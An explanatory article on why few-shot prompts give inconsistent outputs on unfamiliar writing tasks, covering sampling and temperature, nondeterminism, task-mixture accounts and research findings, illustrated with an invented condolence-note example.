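# Few-shot prompting on unfamiliar writing tasks: why outputs vary and how to measure consistency

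## What few-shot prompting is and what counts as inconsistent output

Few-shot prompting is a way of telling a language model what to do by showing it a few worked examples before making a new request. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The prompt is the text a user sends to the model, and the output is the text it returns. The method suits writers because an example conveys tone and length that are hard to describe. However, the same prompt can produce a usable text on one run and one that misses the point on the next. This risk is most obvious when the requested writing task is unlike the examples.

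An invented case shows the trouble. An office worker has a prompt that contains three examples, each a product description with its slogan.

| Product description | Slogan |
|---|---|
| A steel bottle that keeps water cold for 24 hours | Cold today. Cold tomorrow. |
| A bicycle that folds small enough for a train | Fold it. Hold it. Go. |
| A desk lamp that dims itself in the evening | It knows when to say goodnight. |

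Below the examples she asks for something else: a condolence note to Daniel, a colleague whose mother has died. She sends the same prompt five times and gets five texts, also invented:

- Note A: "Dear Daniel, I was so sorry to hear about your mother. Please take all the time you need. We are thinking of you."
- Note B: "Gone from sight. Never from heart."
- Note C: "Daniel, I'm so sorry about your mum. No need to answer this. If you want company at lunch when you're back, come and find me."
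- Note D: "A mother's love. It never runs out."
- Note E: "Dear Daniel, I am sorry that I never met your mother. I will always remember her laugh."

Notes B and D are slogans. Notes A and C are both acceptable, though they have almost no wording in common. Note E starts well but then contradicts itself.

### From probabilities to a text

A model writes a note one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again.

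Temperature is a number that reshapes the probabilities before the pick. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
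|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every row. At the low temperature, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability. At the high temperature, the least likely token's probability rises from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

To sample, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 gives "look up the order" and a draw of 0.70 gives "escalate the case". Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one, so a single different token can change the rest of the text. For example, a condolence note is more likely to continue as a letter if it opens with "Dear" than if it opens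 with "Gone".

A model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of all texts it could produce, with their probabilities. The same unchanged model can produce a good text on one run and a bad one on the next because both come from this distribution. Suppose the condolence prompt yields a slogan one time in five. A user who tries it once has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and a user who tries it five times still has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

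The alternative to sampling is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for the most probable text made GPT-2, then a leading model, produce bland prose that repeated itself, while sampling from the whole vocabulary produced incoherent text. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) still list repetition among the risks of greedy decoding.

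### Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so software usually decodes greedily at that setting. This should produce one text per prompt, but in practice it often produces many. Some recent models do not let users set the temperature at all.

The clearest demonstration that the same prompt can produce different outputs is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

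The differences come from rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give sums that differ in the last digits. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions and shift the scores very slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the shift can change which one ranks higher, and the texts differ from that point on. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten arithmetic is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

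*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the effect as a common flaw in tests that assume greedy decoding is repeatable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same small shifts also change the probabilities at temperatures above zero.

This probably doesn't matter much to someone writing to Daniel. In the Feynman experiment, texts counted as different if they differed anywhere, and the experiment didn't measure whether any of them was a worse answer. Rounding could change the output from a letter to a slogan only if the two were nearly equally probable at some token. Temperature zero is a bigger risk for the user, because if the most probable opening is a slogan's, she will get a slogan nearly every time.

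### Unlike the examples, or unlike the training data

The slogan prompt stretches the original meaning of "few-shot". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 and defined the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model receives several examples of a task, usually 10 to 100 in their tests, and then a new input for *the same task*. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. A prompt with one example is called one-shot, and a prompt with only an instruction is called zero-shot. These terms are still in use. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

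By that definition, the office worker's prompt is few-shot for slogans and zero-shot for condolence notes. The looser, everyday definition is more useful for her problem. In that sense, a few-shot prompt is any prompt that contains a few worked examples before the new request. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, gives a prompt that consists of "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:". It contains no instruction, but the single example is enough to make the task English-to-Spanish translation. Users don't always write the whole prompt themselves. Editors such as Wordcraft, which *Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023) describes, have buttons that send ready-made prompts.

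Here, an unseen task is a request unlike the examples in the prompt, though it may resemble texts in the training data. Condolence notes are common in etiquette guides and on websites, so a model's training data very likely includes thousands of them. The office worker's request counts as unseen only because the examples in the prompt are three slogans.

Researchers have long been unsure what the examples in a few-shot prompt do. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from them or recognises one from its training. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" can mislead, because the examples may only specify a task that the training data already contained. *Task Contamination* (2023) found evidence that some models of the time had been trained on examples of supposedly new tasks. On classification tasks where that was impossible, the models rarely did significantly better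 than always guessing the most common answer.

Researchers have more recently studied when models can go beyond their training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small models on simple mathematical functions. Models trained on a narrow range of tasks could use examples only for tasks within that range, but those trained on a wide enough range could handle the whole space of such tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from the premise that the new task must still have some relation to the training tasks. Linear functions are very different from letters, but the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar tasks also applies to writing. A model may lack the ability to do a task unlike anything in its training. It almost certainly can write a condolence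 note, though the prompt may fail to elicit that ability.

Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) tested prompts similar to the slogan prompt in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*. Each prompt described two tasks, gave one example of the first and asked for an answer to the second. With no example, LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, classified the sentiment of financial news correctly 34.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65.0% with an example from film-review sentiment and fell to 1.4% with one from part-of-speech labelling. The models tended to copy the answer labels of the example task, much as notes B and D copy the form of a slogan. The same part-of-speech example lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy far less, from 57.5% to 50.3%. These models are now old and were choosing among fixed labels, so the experiment shows that a mismatched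 example can make a model fail at a task, but not how often this happens when a current model writes a letter.

### Four meanings of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys research from 2019 onwards and finds no agreed definition of consistency. Some of the definitions contradict each other. The condolence case helps to distinguish four meanings of the term.

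Notes A to E came from one prompt, so the differences between them are run-to-run variation. The comparison is fair only if the model, the settings and the entire input stay the same. This can be hard to guarantee because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a system may add stored memories or retrieved documents to what the user typed, and a provider can update the model.

If the office worker writes "sympathy message" instead of "condolence note", or swaps the lamp for a kettle, her intent has not changed, and any resulting change in the output is prompt sensitivity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) both classify this under "robustness" and keep the word "consistency" for repeated runs. The distinction matters because most people write prompts largely by trial and error, according to *How to Prompt?*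 (Dang, Mecke and colleagues, 2022). Someone who gets note B, changes a word and then gets note A will naturally credit the new word, but the old prompt might also have given note A on its next run. It takes several runs of each wording to distinguish the effect of the wording from variation between runs.

A prompt can also be inconsistent across different requests. Suppose the office worker keeps her three slogans as examples and asks for a condolence note, a resignation letter and a birthday toast. If the letter is fine but the note and toast come out as slogans, the prompt is unreliable, and rerunning the letter request would never reveal the problem. The three texts should not resemble each other, so each should be compared only with its own requirements.

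Note E fails in another way, by contradicting itself within two sentences. Contradiction within a text has its own tests. The puzzle with few-shot prompting is why outputs vary across runs, prompt wordings and requests.

For all three, consistency means how well outputs meant to do the same job meet the same requirements. Notes A and C are consistent in this sense because both address Daniel and express sympathy for his loss, and neither invents a memory or reads like an advertisement.

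None of this makes consistency a measure of quality. Five copies of note B would be perfectly consistent and useless to Daniel. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), have a formula that makes the point exactly. Run a task several times, let $\hat{p}$ be the share of runs that succeed, and compute

$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half succeed. If only notes A and C count as successes, $\hat{p}$ is 0.4 and the consistency score is 0.04. Five slogans would score 1. Because the score doesn't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure, any report of consistency also needs to include the success rate.

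### Open-ended writing and constrained tasks

How much variation a user should accept depends on the task. Holtzman and colleagues distinguished "directed" generation, such as translation and summarisation, where the output transforms the input, from open-ended generation, such as stories, where much more can plausibly come next. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) makes the same distinction but calls the first kind "constrained", which is a clearer term. In a constrained task, a source text largely fixes the content, while in open-ended writing many texts with different content would be acceptable.

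Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide tasks more finely, into eight types. A question with one correct answer should get that answer every time, whereas a request for a riddle should get a different riddle each time. People also find differences harder to judge in more open-ended tasks. In a small study with 22 annotators, pairs of judgements on whether two outputs differed meaningfully matched 99% of the time for questions with one answer and 74% for creative writing.

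The condolence note falls between the two extremes. Its content can vary freely, as notes A and C show, but convention constrains its tone and purpose fairly tightly. Holtzman and colleagues recognized such middle cases, giving goal-oriented dialogue as an example. Much everyday writing probably belongs there too, so two people can easily read the same five notes and disagree about how inconsistent they are.

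There are four competing views of the problem. One is that the examples point the model to the wrong task, so that after three slogans it is likely to write a fourth, whatever the user asks for. Another is that open-ended writing is inherently less reliable than summarisation because no source text constrains the content. A third is that current models vary too little, returning much the same text where a writer would want a choice. The fourth is that scoring methods exaggerate the instability when they treat harmless differences, like those between notes A and C, as failures.

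## The view that the examples point the model to the wrong task

The office worker's prompt gives the model two conflicting clues. The three slogans suggest that another slogan should come next, while the request suggests a condolence note. If neither clue clearly outweighs the other, some runs will produce notes and others slogans. On this view, the model can write to Daniel, and it fails only on the runs where it treats the request as one more product to advertise.

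Researchers often say that a model "infers" or "guesses" its task, which is shorthand for a statement about probabilities. For example, a model that has "guessed" that it should write slogans gives most of its probability to words that would continue a list of slogans.

### A mixture of tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to put this view in mathematical form, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). It argues that most training documents stay the same kind throughout, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers that kind from the text so far. A prompt works like the opening of such a document. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gave "Polish" as the most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was", because every line fits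 a pattern of names followed by nationalities.

Often the opening fits more than one kind of document. The output distribution is then a mixture:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{task}}P(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

Each possible task has its own distribution of texts, and the model's distribution is their weighted sum. (Xie and colleagues write an integral over "concepts", which can vary continuously.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, supplies the weights:

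$$P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})\;\propto\;P(\text{task})\times P(\text{examples}\mid\text{task})\times P(\text{request}\mid\text{task})$$

The first factor, the prior, is how likely the task is before the model processes any of the prompt. The other two measure how well the examples and the request fit that task. Multiplying them assumes that, once the task is fixed, the examples give no further information about the request.

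It is reasonable to treat examples and requests as the same kind of evidence. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that models adapt to instructions, role play and worked examples through one broad ability to use earlier text when predicting later text. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that just rewording the instructions changed how three small models judged identical inputs.

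Suppose that the office worker's prompt could call for only two tasks, "write a slogan" and "write what is asked". The numbers here are invented. The priors are 0.2 for the first task and 0.8 for the second, since current models are heavily trained to follow requests. The three slogans have a likelihood of 0.9 under the first task and 0.1 under the second. The request for a condolence note has a likelihood of 0.2 under the first and 0.9 under the second. The second row of the table gives the result, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

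| Prompt | Weight of "write a slogan" | Weight of "write what is asked" | Share of slogans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with no examples | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.720 | 1 in 19 |
| Request after three slogans | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 1 in 3 |
| Clearer request after three slogans | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.009 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 1 in 9 |
| Request after three condolence notes | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 1 in 163 |

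With the slogans in place, about one run in three goes wrong, so two slogans in five runs, as with notes B and D, would be an ordinary result. If the request in the third row were changed to "Write a letter of condolence, three or four sentences long, to a colleague", its fit with the slogan-writing task would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, because such wording would hardly ever introduce a slogan. The failure rate would then fall to one in nine without any change to the examples.

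The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can read these priors off a real model and the result is sensitive to them. With equal priors, for example, the second row would give a slogan in two of every three runs. The calculation still explains how the same prompt can produce competent texts of two quite different kinds.

At temperature zero, the model picks the most probable first token, so it may not perform the task to which it assigns the most weight. If nearly all condolence notes open with "Dear" and slogans open in many different ways, the model can write a condolence note even when it assigns more weight to the slogan task.

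### What Xie and colleagues proved and tested

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, enough examples settle the question of which task is meant. Compare a wrong task with the right one after *n* examples. The wrong task's relative weight is roughly $e^{nr}$, where *r* is the average logarithm of how much better or worse it fits each example. If *r* is negative, the wrong task's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The condition for this is that each example carries more information about the task than the awkward joins between examples destroy. (Ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".)

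Xie and colleagues then trained small models on 1,000 documents in an artificial language, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models failed to learn from examples when the training documents all came from one concept, when the order of words in training was random, or when the prompt used a concept missing from the training data. In one setting, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered only with more examples. They suspected that the unnatural layout of a few-shot prompt distracted the models.

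The proof doesn't cover the slogan prompt, because it assumes that the examples and the new request share one task. When they don't, the same mathematics implies that each further slogan adds weight to the wrong task, and with enough of them the failures would become nearly certain. The proof also concerns only the most probable answer. Applying it to variation between runs is a natural extension of the theory, but Xie and colleagues didn't test it.

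### Prompts that mix tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested the mixture idea more directly in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They gave models prompts that shuffled together 20 examples of each of several tasks. In one prompt, some sums had answers in digits and others had answers written out in English, French or Spanish. The prompt ended with a new sum, 91 + 83. If the output distribution is a mixture, all four forms of the answer should have a substantial probability. For Llama-3 70B, the four probabilities were 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. Across four such sets of tasks, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and a Qwen model all spread their probability over at least two tasks.

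The mixture depended on the model as well as the prompt. Equal numbers of examples would imply a weight of 0.25 for each task, but Llama-3 70B favoured digits and the Qwen model favoured English words, which is consistent with the models having different priors. Within one family of Qwen models, the larger ones matched the proportions in the prompt more closely, and the same may be true of larger models on ambiguous prompts in general.

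Xiong and colleagues report that after the first token the model tends to settle on a single task, which they call "generation collapse". They mention this as a limitation but don't measure it. If it holds for longer writing, it would explain why notes A and B are so different even though they came from the same probabilities.

The cross-task experiments of Chatterjee and colleagues, which put one example of a different task before the question, are closer to the office worker's situation. They tested all 50 pairings of ten source tasks, which supplied the example, with five target tasks, which supplied the question. Each target task had 500 questions. The table gives average accuracy over the five target tasks, in per cent.

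| Model | No example | With the best source task | With the worst source task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 18.4 | 48.3 (reading comprehension) | 25.5 (labelling names) |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 47.5 | 61.7 (reading comprehension) | 43.5 (labelling parts of speech) |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.8 | 74.9 (easy science questions) | 65.8 (labelling parts of speech) |

The choice of source task mattered a lot, but even an example from the wrong task usually helped. The medical exam questions suggest why. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, yet LLaMA-2 7B scored 4.2% with no example, so it must often have failed to name an option. With an example from any of the ten source tasks, it scored between 23% and 33%. The examples apparently taught the model the right form of answer but little or no medicine.

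Chatterjee and colleagues also chose examples for these prompts that resembled the question in wording. When they picked examples at random instead, LLaMA-2 7B scored 0% on financial sentiment with three of the five source tasks. With similar examples from the same three tasks, it had scored between 45% and 63%. The office worker's prompt is more like the random condition, because three product slogans have almost nothing in common with a condolence note.

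Chatterjee and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. In some, the model copied the labels of the source task, as the previous section described. In others, it repeated the answer to a similar example, or gave the text of the correct option when the instructions asked for its letter. The fourth type matched neither task. Asked whether a sentence was negative, positive or neutral, after an example that labelled every word, LLaMA-2 13B answered "NNNNNN" instead of "neutral". It seems to have taken the initial from one task and the repetition from the other. Note D, "A mother's love. It never runs out", is a similar hybrid, with a suitable subject in an unsuitable form. A model that strictly chose between the two tasks couldn't produce such a text, so the model must sometimes mix them within one output as well as between outputs.

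These older models were choosing labels, not writing letters, but interference between tasks also arises in ordinary conversation, where earlier turns act as unintended examples. In *LLM Task Interference* (2024), Gupta, Sheth and colleagues tried 15 switches from one task to another across five datasets and found that many of them significantly lowered performance on the second task compared with a prompt that had no history. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) extends the idea to models that also process images, but its baseline is a history of examples from the same task. In the worked example above, the slogans raise the failure rate to 1 in 3, up from 1 in 19 with no examples and 1 in 163 with examples from the same task. A user needs the first comparison to decide whether to delete her examples and the second to decide whether to replace them.

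### Wordcraft and the character named Sarah

The best-known evidence from real writing comes from Wordcraft, the story editor whose buttons send ready-made prompts to Google's LaMDA model. In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) commissioned 13 professional writers, including novelists, poets and a comedian, to write a story with it. The writers had eight weeks, kept journals and gave two interviews.

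Each button sent LaMDA a few-shot prompt that the writers couldn't see. The prompt for elaborating on a phrase contained four examples, followed by the writer's own story and selected phrase. In one example, the story so far was a line about a tree's long shadow creeping up a pavement, the instruction was to describe the tree, and the answer described an old oak on a small town's main street.

These hidden examples affected the output in ways the writers noticed but couldn't explain. The research team had written the examples with fantasy in mind, and Wordcraft worked better for fantasy than for other genres. Several buttons had examples containing the name "Sarah", and Wordcraft suggested a character called Sarah for every participant's story.

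Other failures were intermittent. One writer wanted an "I remember" poem, in which every line begins with those words, and Wordcraft followed the form only some of the time. Another asked for lists of story pitches but didn't always get them in list format. A request to rewrite a passage in the style of Gertrude Stein seemed to work, while the same request for Franz Kafka failed.

The study had no control condition, so it can't show that wrong guesses about the task explain all of these results. Nobody removed the examples, or changed Sarah to another name, and compared the outputs. There is still strong evidence that the name Sarah came from the prompts, because it was in them and it is hard to see why else it would turn up in 13 unrelated stories. The evidence from the poem is weaker, because LaMDA may have followed the hidden examples instead of the writer's form, or it may have been poor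 at keeping to a form. Stein's repetitive style may also be easier to imitate than Kafka's, whatever the prompt contains.

This version of LaMDA could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, so when the story and the examples together exceeded that limit, the software cut off part of one or the other. A writer who pressed the same button in week one and week six may therefore have sent quite different prompts.

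The task-guessing account also doesn't easily explain Sarah. When Wordcraft added her to a story, it was still doing the right task and had only carried over a detail. The mixture formula can cover this if "continue a story about Sarah" counts as a separate task, but then almost any feature of a text could count as one. A simpler explanation is that models reinforce whatever repeats. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested this with worked maths examples that all contained the phrase "Let's think step by step". The examples made the model more likely to produce the phrase, and masking elements that the examples shared removed much of this effect. In another test, the more often option D was the correct answer in the examples, the more the model favoured D.

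The two mechanisms call for different fixes. If the model has inferred the wrong task, a clearer request should help. But it may not stop the model from reusing the name Sarah, because "continue my story" was already clear. The obvious fix for that would be to vary the names in the examples.

### The objection from random labels

A well-known experiment seems to undermine this account. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a review calling a film wonderful might be labelled "negative". If models work out the task from the examples, this should have ruined their performance. Across 26 datasets and 12 set-ups (six models, each used in two ways), accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple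 choice.

Min and colleagues then altered other features of the examples. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated sources lowered the scores of several models by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered the scores of models that generated the label directly by 5 to 16 points. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, they were about as useful as no examples, or worse. The models evidently used the look of the inputs, the set of possible answers and the layout, but made little use of which answer belonged to which input.

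This result fits the slogan case rather well, despite the objection that a model can hardly be learning its task from the examples if it ignores what they teach. The trouble with notes B and D is that they copy the *format* of the examples. They are short and punchy, with no greeting, and the model could produce them without having learned how a lamp relates to its slogan. Min and colleagues suggest that a run of input-label pairs prompts the model to mimic the overall format and complete the new item in the same way, which fairly describes what happens to the condolence request.

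The finding is also compatible with the Bayesian formula. A review with the wrong label is still a review followed by a sentiment word, so it is good evidence that the task is judging sentiment, which the model already learned to do in training. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the result in much the same way, suggesting that models recover a task they have already learned rather than learn a new one. Xie and colleagues had shown that the inputs themselves carry information about the task, not only their pairing with outputs.

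This reply makes the account compatible both with models following their examples and with models disregarding them, so it is hard to refute unless someone measures the priors and the fits separately. Min and colleagues also tested only classification and multiple choice. They expected the result to extend to generated text but noted that the test would be hard to build, since it needs outputs that are wrong for their inputs but otherwise typical. It is unclear, for example, what would make a slogan wrong for a lamp.

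The finding also holds less well for newer models. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used a harsher version of the test, reversing every label so that praise was always "negative". On a set of film reviews, small models kept giving the conventional answer, but large ones often followed the reversed labels. Larger recent models can therefore use the content of examples as well as the format, which makes good examples more valuable and unsuitable ones potentially more misleading.

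### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

In the most encouraging recent evidence, larger models coped better with unsuitable examples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the cross-task idea in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, using newer open models, including Google's Gemma 3, and six sets of maths and logic problems. In one comparison, the examples came from puzzles about putting objects in order and the questions asked for multi-step deductions. The examples lowered the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy by 27.6 points, from 93.0% to 65.4%. The 12-billion model lost 4.0 points, and the 27-billion model gained 0.8. With the largest model, examples from another domain lowered accuracy in only five of the pairings and often raised it, by as much as 12.3 points.

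These were all reasoning problems, though, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to shared structure. A worked deduction can show a model how to lay out an argument on a different subject. Slogans share little structure with a condolence note, so a large model's ability to use examples from other tasks should help the office worker less. She may still benefit from its resistance to distraction.

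Wen and colleagues found that this resistance can be unstable. They tested publicly released copies of OLMo 3, a family of open models, saved throughout training. One test listed three sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, while doing the arithmetic gives 8. The 32-billion-parameter version was right 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% of the time at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests hardly changed during training. The 7-billion-parameter version was more likely to copy the pattern throughout.

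This variation is between successive versions of a model, not between runs of one version. The models were also unfinished, as they had not yet been trained to follow requests. Still, the slogan prompt involves the same choice between continuing the pattern and doing what is asked. If finished models behave at all similarly, a routine update could make a reliable prompt unreliable without changing any published benchmark score.

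Evidence from models that do follow instructions also supports this view. Camassa and Shiller (2026), as summarised in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), gave models an explicit instruction along with repeated examples that contradicted it. The models could switch from obeying the instruction to continuing the pattern, and standard capability tests did not reliably predict which models would. The office worker's case is similar, except that her slogans fail to match her request without contradicting it outright.

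A model can misread a task even without examples in the prompt. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave small models an instruction that conflicted with the usual aim of a familiar task, and documented failures to follow it on three tasks. In the formula's terms, the prior for the familiar task outweighed the request. A user who deletes her example slogans removes one source of error, but the model may still misread the task for this reason.

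Newer models also still copy surface features. *From Harm to Help* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When an example shared many words with the question, the models often copied its steps and sometimes its conclusion. In one case, the example and the question both mentioned the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model did the same for a question about divisibility by 22, where the method doesn't work. The risk here comes from examples that look too much like the request, which is the opposite of the situation with the slogan prompt.

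Two studies involve actual writing. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) asked models for a sentence containing given words in a given order. The researchers then added one example sentence, which began "My favorite words are" and listed the words. Most models' sentences became more alike, but the models also frequently ignored the template and wrote something more natural, so both the example and training habits influenced the outputs. After seeing the example, two large Llama models kept to the required order better, while the others did considerably worse.

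In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), the prompt contained a secret word that the models had to keep out of their text. They avoided the word, but its meaning leaked into their topics and descriptions. Telling them to try harder reversed the direction of the leak without eliminating it. The prompts contained no examples, so this is only indirect evidence about few-shot prompts, but it suggests that the problem Wordcraft had with Sarah is not confined to old models, and that an instruction to ignore part of a prompt may not work.

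None of these studies tested a current model by showing it one kind of writing, requesting another and counting the failures over many runs. A simple test would be to send the condolence request 100 times after three slogans, 100 times with no examples and 100 times after three condolence notes. With the invented numbers used earlier, the account predicts about 33, 5 and 1 slogans respectively. Only the order of these figures matters, and if slogans were equally common in all three conditions, the account would be wrong about this prompt. The failures should also be recognisable as competent attempts at the wrong task. Note E is plainly a letter, so a wrong guess about the task can't explain its failure.

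## The view that open-ended writing is less reliable than summarisation by nature

In note E, the writer never met Daniel's mother but will always remember her laugh. The office worker's prompt didn't specify whether the two had met, so the model had to invent an answer and keep to it. On this view, such failures come from the task itself, because open-ended writing leaves the model too much to decide.

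Suppose she had instead asked for a summary of this memo (also invented): "The canteen will close from 3 to 14 March while electricians rewire the kitchen. The café next door will give staff 10% off." The memo supplies the dates, the reason and the discount. A condolence note has no source text, so the model must decide how well the writer knew the mother, whether to offer help and how formal to be. A story leaves even more open, including the plot, the characters and the setting. Two runs can differ on any of these decisions, and a run can also get one wrong.

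### Differing more and failing more often

The argument conflates the claim that open-ended outputs differ more from run to run with the claim that they are acceptable less often. These claims need separate evidence. A researcher can test the first by measuring the average distance between pairs of outputs, but to test the second, someone has to check each output against the requirements of the job. Neither result determines the other, as the office worker's requests show.

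| | Mostly acceptable | Mostly unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs much alike | Five correct summaries of the memo in nearly the same words | Five copies of note B |
| Outputs very different | Notes A and C, and others as good | Five slogans on five different themes |

For creative writing, variety may even be the goal. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which reviews research on the diversity of model outputs, treats variety as what users want from stories and brainstorming, and predictable output as the main failure. Jain and colleagues also dispute the common belief that variety lowers quality. They measured both in ways suited to each task, and the trade-off seemed to come largely from how other researchers had defined them. In medicine, a wrong note can do harm. For *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Arana and colleagues had 12 models write clinical notes repeatedly, and scored identical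 wording separately from identical meaning.

Summaries may even fail more often than letters, because a summary contains many facts that a reader can check, and one wrong fact may spoil it. Suppose a summary has ten facts and the model gets each right 98% of the time, independently of the others. All ten will be right in about 82% of summaries ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$). A condolence note might only have to address Daniel, express sympathy and invent nothing. If the model meets each of these requirements 95% of the time, again independently, about 86% of notes will be acceptable ($0.95^3 \approx 0.86$). These numbers are invented, and real errors tend to occur together. But the example shows that a source text adds requirements as well as guidance, so even if letters vary more than summaries, it doesn't follow that fewer of them are acceptable.

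### How much people vary

Some variation comes from the task itself. Ten people who continue the same story opening will write ten different stories, while ten translators of one sentence will mostly agree on what it means. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) call this "production variability" and measure models against it. They say it arises because people in the same situation may want to say different things and may phrase the same thing differently. In translation, the source sentence almost completely determines what to say, so translators differ mainly in phrasing.

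They picked four tasks for which datasets already held at least five human texts per input, and one model for each task.

| Task | Inputs | Human texts per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-German translation | 500 sentences | 10 | OpusMT |
| Rewriting a sentence more simply | 2,000 sentences | 10 | Flan-T5-large |
| Storytelling | 759 prompts from a Reddit forum | 5 to 92 | GPT-2 large |
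| Dialogue | 1,028 short conversations | 5 | DialoGPT-medium |

For each input they took pairs of texts and measured three distances, each from 0 to 1. The lexical distance is the share of words, counted over both texts, that have no match in the other text. For example, notes B and D ("Gone from sight. Never from heart" and "A mother's love. It never runs out") have 13 words in total and share only "never". Eleven of the 13 words therefore have no match, which gives a distance of 0.85, although the two notes fail in the same way. The syntactic distance applies the same calculation to sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun, and so compares sentence structure. The semantic distance compares numerical representations of what the texts mean.

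The human texts varied roughly as the view predicts. Translations and simplifications of the same sentence were similar to each other, while replies in dialogue differed most in wording, meaning and sentence structure. Stories varied nearly as much as dialogue in wording and meaning, but their sentence structure varied about as little as that of translations. Much of the extra variation in open-ended writing therefore comes from the task, and it would be odd to count it against a model.

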